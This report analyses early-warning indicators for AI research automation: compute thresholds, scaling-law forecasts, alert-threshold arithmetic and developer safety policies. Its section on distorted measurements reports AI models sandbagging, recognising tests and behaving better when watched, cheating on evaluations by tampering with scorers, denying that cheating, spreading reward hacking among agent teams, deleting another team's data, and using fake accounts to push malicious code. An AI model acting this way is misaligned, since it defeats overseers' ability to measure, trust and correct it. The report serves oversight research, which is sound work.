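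The opposite case starts from past rates of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that continued once AI did all the research, each improvement would add more research effort than the next one required, and AI could become dramatically more capable within months on a fixed stock of chips. The paper treats fixed compute as a major obstacle. It measures past research effort by the number of human researchers, but their compute was growing too, so the evidence doesn't establish how fast software would have improved if compute had stayed fixed.

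Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that full automation of AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Its evidence included surveys of researchers on compute bottlenecks. In the footnote's example, at the low end of that range, full automation would less than double the rate of AI progress.

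## Compute, forecasts and the time left to respond

The faster AI progresses, the less time there is to respond to a warning. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, gives the earliest warning because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins.

### What a developer knows before training

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. Companies already have to plan large runs carefully because they are so expensive. One Nvidia A100 chip performs at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 of them for more than five weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm such use without seeing the model's design or data.

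A compute threshold also covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes it as the main trigger for an international pause in AI development. One co-author's organisation, PauseAI, campaigns for such a pause.

### Gains that training compute leaves out

Training compute is only loosely connected to danger. More compute usually lowers a model's error in training, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but there are exceptions at every step. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, but generally not use it alone to decide which safeguards to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions on compute.

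Better algorithms weaken the connection between training compute and capability every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would once have needed nine times as many. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a set level on broad tests with less compute than before. But regulators could lower it only after someone had trained and tested the more efficient model.

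Other gains come after the base model is finished. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, describes how a model can do better by using more compute on each answer. One method of combining many attempts brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Better tools also help. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

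Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one, which lets it acquire some of the larger model's ability. A count of the small model's training compute leaves out the compute that its developer, or a competitor, used to train the larger model.

Even counting training compute has become harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Goemans and colleagues note that the later stages have required more and more resources since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A regulator who still followed the 2024 advice would miss a growing share of the compute that makes models more capable.

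### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts how a larger one will do. The best-established laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. In a common form,

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + aC^{-b}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the avoidable loss. Such curves have held while scale grew by more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

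Governance is concerned with what models can do, however, and performance on a given task is much harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls before it rises as models grow.

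Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with the data fixed, the relationship between the two holds across changes in a model's size, its design and even how it splits up text. But developers change their data from one generation of models to the next, so a relationship fitted to the last generation may not hold for the new one.

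### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described abilities that were absent in small models, present in large ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the small ones. If dangerous abilities appeared in this way, tests of smaller models would give no warning.

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of score, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose an answer takes ten steps and is wrong if any step is wrong. As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 95%, its share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%. The model seems to improve suddenly if only final answers are scored, even though its accuracy on each step improved gradually. An evaluator who measured the steps could have anticipated the change.

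*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Even on gradual measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer, performance began to improve only once loss fell below a certain threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. Because loss is predictable, the threshold is useful for forecasting later models, but someone has to observe it in a first model.

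### The best recent forecasts

Many forecasters now predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then convert that loss into accuracy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did this for 17 tasks and combined the results into a forecast for a broader set of 22. It predicted an average score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865. The forecast was close, but averaging can hide errors on single tasks. The model also used only about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 80,000 times fewer than a run of 10²⁶ operations.

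In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each next word or word fragment. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of the expert's solution well, so this measure can improve before test scores do.

The researchers tested their forecasting method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from its training. They used snapshots from the first 80,000 steps to forecast the model's accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On one test, all three methods fitted the early data well, but the forecast from loss missed the final score by 9.4 points. A good fit to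 past results is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

For a regulator, the highest score that anyone is likely to get from a given amount of compute matters more than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that 98% of models should stay below at each level of compute, then checked this boundary against models released in the following three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the target. The method was least stable in mathematics, where AI was improving fast and the boundary kept rising for the same amount of compute.

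The smaller models available limit how far ahead such forecasts can reach. On one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) got useful forecasts only from models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in compute, so a run a hundredth that size would cost about $700,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

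None of these four forecasts covered AI agents doing long research tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did cover agents, including their results on METR's RE-Bench, but had to forecast from release dates because most leading developers no longer disclose training compute. Outsiders therefore often can't see training compute, which is the earliest signal.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

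Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, relied on forecasts of this kind. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern. If a model failed and the next level of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause the model's training.

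The sixfold buffer could shrink to a factor of 1.5 between tests, because a model could narrowly pass one test and have four times the effective compute by the next. If the training run had lasted 60 days by then, it would use up the rest of the buffer in another 30. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in the company's later illustration, the full buffer equals about ten months of progress, or five months at double that pace.

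Evaluators need to know how a model would perform with six times the effective compute if a test is to give warning that far ahead of a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

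The policy that Anthropic adopted that month dropped the sixfold figure. It required full testing after a fourfold gain in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, the methods for getting a model to show its full ability. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. It made informal forecasts of what the next round of tests would show, and if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This rightly put the burden of proof on the company, but gave outsiders no stated margin to check.

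To avoid rushed work, Anthropic had also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, in a year when AI progress was probably speeding up.

### How early the alarm has to come

The margin a company needs can be worked out from two numbers. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months, and testing and responding together take *r* months. During that time, ability doubles *r*/*d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *r*/*d*. For the response to be ready in time,

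$$\text{alert threshold} = \frac{\text{level of concern}}{2^{r/d}}$$

The table shows how many times lower the alert threshold must be than the level of concern. It uses two METR estimates of the doubling time for time horizons, the November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months and an earlier one of seven months.

| Time for testing and response | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
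| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 100 | 11 |

Suppose a government considers a time horizon of 160 hours (about a month of work) dangerous and needs a year to respond. At the slower pace, its alert threshold would be 49 hours. At the faster pace, it would be 16 hours, which the best public models had already passed by November 2026.

By the same formula, if a test understates ability by half, the warning comes one doubling time late. In 2024, Anthropic chose the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours as an early checkpoint for research automation. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, so at the slower pace a warning set at eight hours would come 14 months later than one set at two, and at the faster pace seven months later.

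An acceleration shortens the lead time further. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5 halfway through a year-long response, ability would grow 5.9-fold instead of the expected 3.3-fold. This loss of lead time is a serious flaw in an indicator of research automation, which is meant to warn of acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate did not yet show a slowdown, and a planner who assumes the shorter doubling time risks only an early alarm.

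### How long responses take

The time *r* starts when a model gains the ability, even if no one notices until later. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, up to six months could pass before the next full round of tests, which was meant to take about a month. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those seven months alone require a 3.8-fold margin.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets some shorter deadlines. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. When it seeks outside review of a risk report, it sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. These deadlines limit the time for analysis, but the 30 days for an internal model begin only once the company makes that determination.

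A company can take some protective steps within days, such as stopping a training run or restricting access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One company's 2024 policy also listed temporary measures, including blocking some of the model's answers and storing its weights on an isolated network.

Building a new level of safeguards takes much longer. In September 2023, Anthropic was preparing the measures for ASL-3, the next safety level in its policy. Thirteen months later it was still building them, and it expected the security standard to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Anthropic might have worked faster in response to an alarm, but at the faster pace, a company that needs 13 months has to start when models are at one-twelfth of the level of concern.

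Nobody knows how long the strongest safeguards for automated AI research would take to develop. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its plan, which aim to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, but such research has no dependable finishing date. Without a value for *r*, the formula gives no alert threshold, and the company would have to be ready to pause until the safeguards existed.

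Governments face the same problem, but their procedures are slower. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrived in the late 2020s. At the faster pace, time horizons grow tenfold between annual assessments. If passing and applying a new law took two years, the warning for a 160-hour horizon would have to come when the horizon was about 1.6 hours, a level models passed in 2025. A government that wants to respond within months needs to have the legal powers already.

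### Jumps between models and testing during training

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but companies release models one at a time, and a single release can add six months of progress at once, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's own index. If the previous model was just below the alert threshold, a jump of that size uses up six months of lead time before anyone tests the new model. To keep a full year for the response, a company would need a margin of 18 months, or a factor of 32 at the faster pace.

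Testing during training can catch a model partway through such a jump if the tests are close enough together. In a 100-day run at constant speed, tests at every fourfold increase in compute would fall on about days 6, 25 and 100, leaving 75 days between the last two. Weekly tests during those 75 days would limit the growth in compute between tests to less than a third.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also used a simpler check. Once one model required ASL-3 security, the company would compare any new model with it during training, and would pause training if the new model was equally capable and the security wasn't yet in place. This check requires no forecast, but it works only for a level of ability that an earlier model has already reached.

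Forecasts could give more warning. Patel and colleagues made theirs from an early share of training that, in the same 100-day run, would be complete by day 6, leaving 94 days to prepare or to stop. But they tested those forecasts on multiple-choice questions and a single small model, so a company would take a large risk by relying on them to rule out a dangerous ability.

Unfinished models can also look weaker than they will be. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from the main training run were close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore called for fine-tuning partly trained models before testing them. Even fine-tuning can't show what people will later achieve with better tools or more compute per answer, so evaluators have to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use.

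## How models, developers and secrecy distort the measurements

An alert threshold gives the planned warning only if the score reflects what AI systems can do. The score may be wrong because of how the model behaved in the test or what the developer chose to measure and report. It may also be out of date because the developer already uses a stronger model than the one evaluators tested.

### Scores below a model's ability

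A model's score is only a lower bound on its capability when elicitation is weak because evaluators gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. The small open model that matched much larger ones when researchers combined many of its attempts would have scored far lower if evaluators had allowed it only one.

Karnofsky's argument that a model failing a test is good evidence of safety holds only if the evaluators tried hard to get it to pass. They can't prove that nobody else would do better, but they can have a second team try to raise the score. A large gain suggests there is more ability left to find.

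Better tools may not help if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted. It had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. As with ordered sabotage, researchers can test a detector on underperformance they caused, but not on a model that starts underperforming on its own.

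*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that much of the evidence on sandbagging comes from the reasoning that models write down as they work. That evidence may be getting weaker, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers also use models to build the tests. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug their own evaluation systems.

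For research automation, test results can be checked against records of daily work. A model that writes most of a company's code can't easily hide its coding ability in a test. If its scores stagnate while staff give it longer and harder jobs, the tests may be understating its ability. This check doesn't work for abilities that nobody uses at work, such as weapons advice, and it isn't available until staff start using the model.

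### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. In earlier work on sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to.

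Other figures are much lower because they count something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had another model use readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to judge whether its awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. The judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, but this is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Putting 29%, 43% and 96% on one chart would misleadingly show a dramatic rise, whereas the comparison among the four models judged in the same way supports only a moderate one.

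None of these figures measures how much better or worse the models behaved because they were aware of being tested. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic published neither the size nor the direction of that effect for Mythos 5.2. Researchers can estimate the effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, the safety document released with it. With its awareness suppressed, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. The ordinary tests had therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat better behaved than it was, but even with suppression its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of two older models that Anthropic had left unaltered.

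This remedy requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for behaviour such as deception increasingly need such access. Suppressing one representation may also change others, so the second result is an imperfect measure of how the model behaves in normal use.

Without such experiments, a fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training or from models detecting the test. Evaluators can also make the opposite error of excusing bad behaviour because the model believed its surroundings were simulated.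 *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief, and that it frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence.

Measurements of ability are less affected by a model's awareness that it is being tested. That awareness doesn't help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, so it lowers an ability score only if the model also has some reason to underperform. Measurements of behaviour are much more vulnerable, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants to shift the emphasis from pre-release tests towards staged release and live monitoring.

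### When a model cheats

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

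| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Not at all | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | More than 270 h | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is over 16 months of progress.

Each method has a bias. Counting cheated attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with ability it didn't show. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores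 that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluation relied in part on the developer's own results.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber-security tests. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train the models. AISI manually reviews transcripts before it publishes any capability result. This is probably the best available remedy, but the time it takes shortens the warning.

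How often AI agents cheat varies enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan tests this on ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

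GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

Suppose two models can each solve half the tasks in another test without cheating, and every attempt to cheat works. A model that cheats at Fable 5.2's rate would score 52% if evaluators missed the cheating and 48% if they counted it as failure. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, the scores would be 81% and 19%. METR believes the wording of instructions affects cheating rates, so real rates will differ from test to test. But if rates differ this much between two developers' models, or between this year's models and last year's, comparing their scores can be badly misleading.

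Cheating rates measured in single agents may also be a poor guide to cheating in teams of agents, which laboratories increasingly use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with some 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A research task that shows little cheating with one agent may therefore need checking again when a company runs hundreds.

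A partial remedy is to plant shortcuts in a test and have a program detect when a model takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with a leading set of coding tasks, so that finding the cheats no longer depended on human readers or another model's judgement. The method reliably measures how often a model takes the planted shortcuts, but the model may still find others that nobody planted.

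### Goodhart's law

Developers also influence the measurements. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Test scores and real ability rise together as long as developers are just building better models. But when money or regulation depends on the score, a developer benefits from changing the score without changing the model's ability.

Whether a result is distorted upwards or downwards depends on its consequences for the developer. Developers want high scores on the tests that customers compare, low measured rates of misbehaviour, and low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, where a high score would oblige them to add safeguards.

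Training towards a benchmark is the most familiar form of distortion. It includes contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. The earlier comparison of tests whose results developers publish with other tests found at most a small effect on general capability scores. The problem may be worse for tests of misbehaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the safety benchmarks. Anthropic recognises the danger too, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on contamination and "Goodharting".

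METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and so would probably have noticed something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the developer did not train against the measurement. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training on the model's written reasoning, which keeps that reasoning useful as evidence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason.

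A company can also mislead with accurate figures by choosing which to publish. Suppose it runs five equally good tests of a dangerous ability, each with a standard error equal to two months of progress, and reports only the lowest result. On average, it will understate the ability by about 2.3 months. Listing the tests in advance and publishing all the results would remove this bias. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA. An exception is the tracker from Gray Swan, which runs the tests itself and publishes every result.

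Ambiguous results leave even more room for distortion. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, so it may have believed what it published. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought the company was further from a twofold speed-up than its own researchers did.

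An outside evaluation can also give false reassurance when it tests a different threshold from the one in the developer's claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the models were below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the next threshold up, "Critical". METR's finding is consistent with OpenAI's stronger claim but doesn't confirm it.

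Companies also have a reason not to hide strong results, which can attract customers and investors. MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, observed that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic appeared around the time of the company's large share sale. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as too powerful for general release, a warning that also promotes the model.

Companies have an incentive to overstate their progress to customers and investors and to understate it to regulators. These incentives don't cancel out, because they usually apply to different numbers. A company can advertise a record coding score and still judge that its model falls short of the threshold for automating research. Regulators could require companies to base their threshold decisions on the same figures they give to customers and investors, so that a company that understated its progress to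 the regulator would also have to understate it to the market.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Outsiders mostly test released models, while companies use stronger ones internally. METR's November survey by Kinniment and colleagues, for instance, covers only public models. If a company uses each new model for three months before release and time horizons double every 3.6 months, its best internal model has a horizon about 1.8 times as long as its best public one, or 3.2 times as long if the gap is six months.

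A constant delay between developing models and releasing them shifts the public trend later without changing its slope. But if companies start holding models back for longer, public progress appears to slow while internal progress continues, and outsiders may relax at the wrong time.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how quickly a result can become outdated. About a month after the model's launch, AISI tested a newer version. In three of ten attempts, it completed a simulated cyber attack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Most other evaluators couldn't have discovered this because Anthropic had withheld the model from general release.

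### Remedies for secrecy

One remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The terms matter as much as the access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information, which at least showed readers how much was missing.

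Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR also acknowledges on its website that it has received access and computing credits from five developers. METR's lack of authority is the most serious problem. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive gave as a precedent, act for a regulator that a bank can't dismiss. Even so, METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so an evaluator without legal powers can correct a company's account of itself, although it can't make the company act.

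Audits are narrower checks that compare reported figures with records such as payrolls, invoices and computing logs. They work well for headcount or spending, but poorly for estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused, because no accepted method exists for doing so. Cotra argues that talk of verifying safety claims is premature for this reason, and that evaluators should publish their evidence so that others can develop standards. Other researchers can't learn from an evaluator's private judgement, even if it is right.

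If companies report to a government in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, the government can still publish industry totals. They name four promising candidates: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of spending. Totals protect each company's secrets but can hide a large change at one company. If five companies use equal amounts of compute for internal AI agents and one of them triples its use, the total rises by 40%, just as it would if all five had grown by 40%. The government would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.

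Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it riskier for a company to falsify measurements, because any employee who knows the real figures could report them. It costs little and doesn't require the company's consent, but it doesn't produce regular measurements. It may also become less valuable as AI takes over research, since fewer people will know what the company is doing.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some data. Anthropic argues that certain details could help malicious actors, and that information about compute and training is commercially sensitive. The argument is unusually strong for research automation, because an account of what made one company faster could make its competitors faster too. But it applies mainly to methods. A company can usually publish a growth rate or a count of incidents without revealing its methods, and let a regulator or evaluator see the rest.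 The harder cases are figures that reveal strategy by themselves, such as how a company divides its compute.

### The indicators that are hardest to distort

Physical indicators are the hardest to falsify. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Suppliers, power companies and landlords keep their own records, so a developer would have to corrupt several of them at once to hide a large cluster. Smuggled chips, training runs spread over many small sites and better algorithms would all weaken this check. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

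A count of chips gives little information about research automation, because outsiders can't see whether the chips serve customers or run AI systems that do research. A company's logs can show this, and an auditor can check that the logged total matches the hardware. But the company still decides which work to label as research, so the labels are the part most worth auditing.

When a model completes a private task without cheating, the result is hard to dispute once someone has read the transcript, because it shows the model doing the work. A failure could come from weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or a cheat that evaluators counted as a failure. Tests are therefore more reliable when they indicate a risk than when they indicate none. Staff surveys and a company's own interpretation of a borderline result are the easiest to distort, because the people making the judgement may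 have a stake in the answer and outsiders have no record to check it against.

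## Combining indicators and choosing where the threshold lies

Since any indicator can be wrong, a company or regulator will usually want several. It then needs a rule for what to do when the indicators conflict, and a threshold that reflects how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do.

### Ways to combine signals

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research will accelerate sharply in the next six months. An indicator gives an alarm 80% of the time when the acceleration is coming and 15% of the time when it isn't. The table shows how three simple rules for combining five such indicators perform if the indicators' errors are unrelated.

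| Rule for acting | Events caught | False alarms when no event is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 99.97% | 56% |
| At least three alarms | 94% | 2.7% |
| All five alarms | 33% | Under 0.01% |

A rule that triggers a response when any one indicator crosses its threshold misses almost nothing but causes many false alarms, so it suits responses that take little effort. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this kind of rule for internal reporting in a possible US government AI project. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The regular reports don't depend on test results, so weak elicitation or cheating on the tests wouldn't stop every report.

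Requiring every indicator to cross its threshold before acting nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two thirds of the events. It also makes manipulation easy, because a company can prevent action by keeping a single indicator below its threshold.

The three-alarm rule looks like an excellent compromise only if the indicators' errors are unrelated. If all five indicators always erred together, every rule in the table would catch 80% of events and give false alarms 15% of the time.

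Counting alarms gives every indicator equal weight. A more elaborate score can give better indicators more weight and reflect how high each reading is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies use a similar method, an internal model that estimates the degree of research automation from the experiments agents run, the code they write, their error rates and the problems staff delegate to them.

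In a combined score, a low reading on one component can cancel a high reading on another. If a company gave equal weight to research judgement and code volume, a fall in code volume could hide a large gain in judgement. A change to the formula can also be mistaken for a change in what the score measures. The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI publishes a Risk Index for leading models, and *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that its highest value for loss of control rose 50% in a year. In August 2026, shortly after the second version of the monitoring platform launched, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), announced that the indices had risen severalfold. To interpret such a rise, a reader needs scores for old and new models calculated with the same version of the platform.

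Instead of a score, an analyst can keep a running probability and update it with each signal. In 1,000 half-years like the one in the example, the event comes in 100, and the indicator gives an alarm in 80 of those. It also gives 135 false alarms in the other 900. Only 80 of the 215 alarms are right, so one alarm raises the probability from 10% to 37%. Written with odds, the update is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no event})}$$

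The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.80/0.15, or 5.3. A silent indicator multiplies them by 0.20/0.85, or 0.24.

| Readings | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 37% |
| Two independent alarms | 76% |
| Two alarms, where one indicator copies the other half the time | 48% |
| Two alarms from indicators that always err together | 37% |
| One alarm and one independent silence | 12% |
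| Two independent silences | 0.6% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this method is also a weighted score, but its weights come from error rates rather than someone's judgment of how important each indicator is. Its weakness is that someone has to supply those rates and estimate how much the errors overlap. An analyst who wrongly treats two indicators as independent will report 76% when the evidence supports only 37%.

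### Which research metrics share errors

Two indicators share an error when one mistake can move both. The table groups research metrics by shared error and suggests a second source that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

| Indicators | Error they share | More independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, capability indices, coding tests | Training that favours tasks a computer can check | Logs of the work AI does inside companies |
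| Staff surveys, code volume | Enthusiasm for AI's output, whatever its value | Records of researchers' time |
| Experiments per researcher, compute's share of spending | Purchases of more chips | Speed-ups on a fixed research task |
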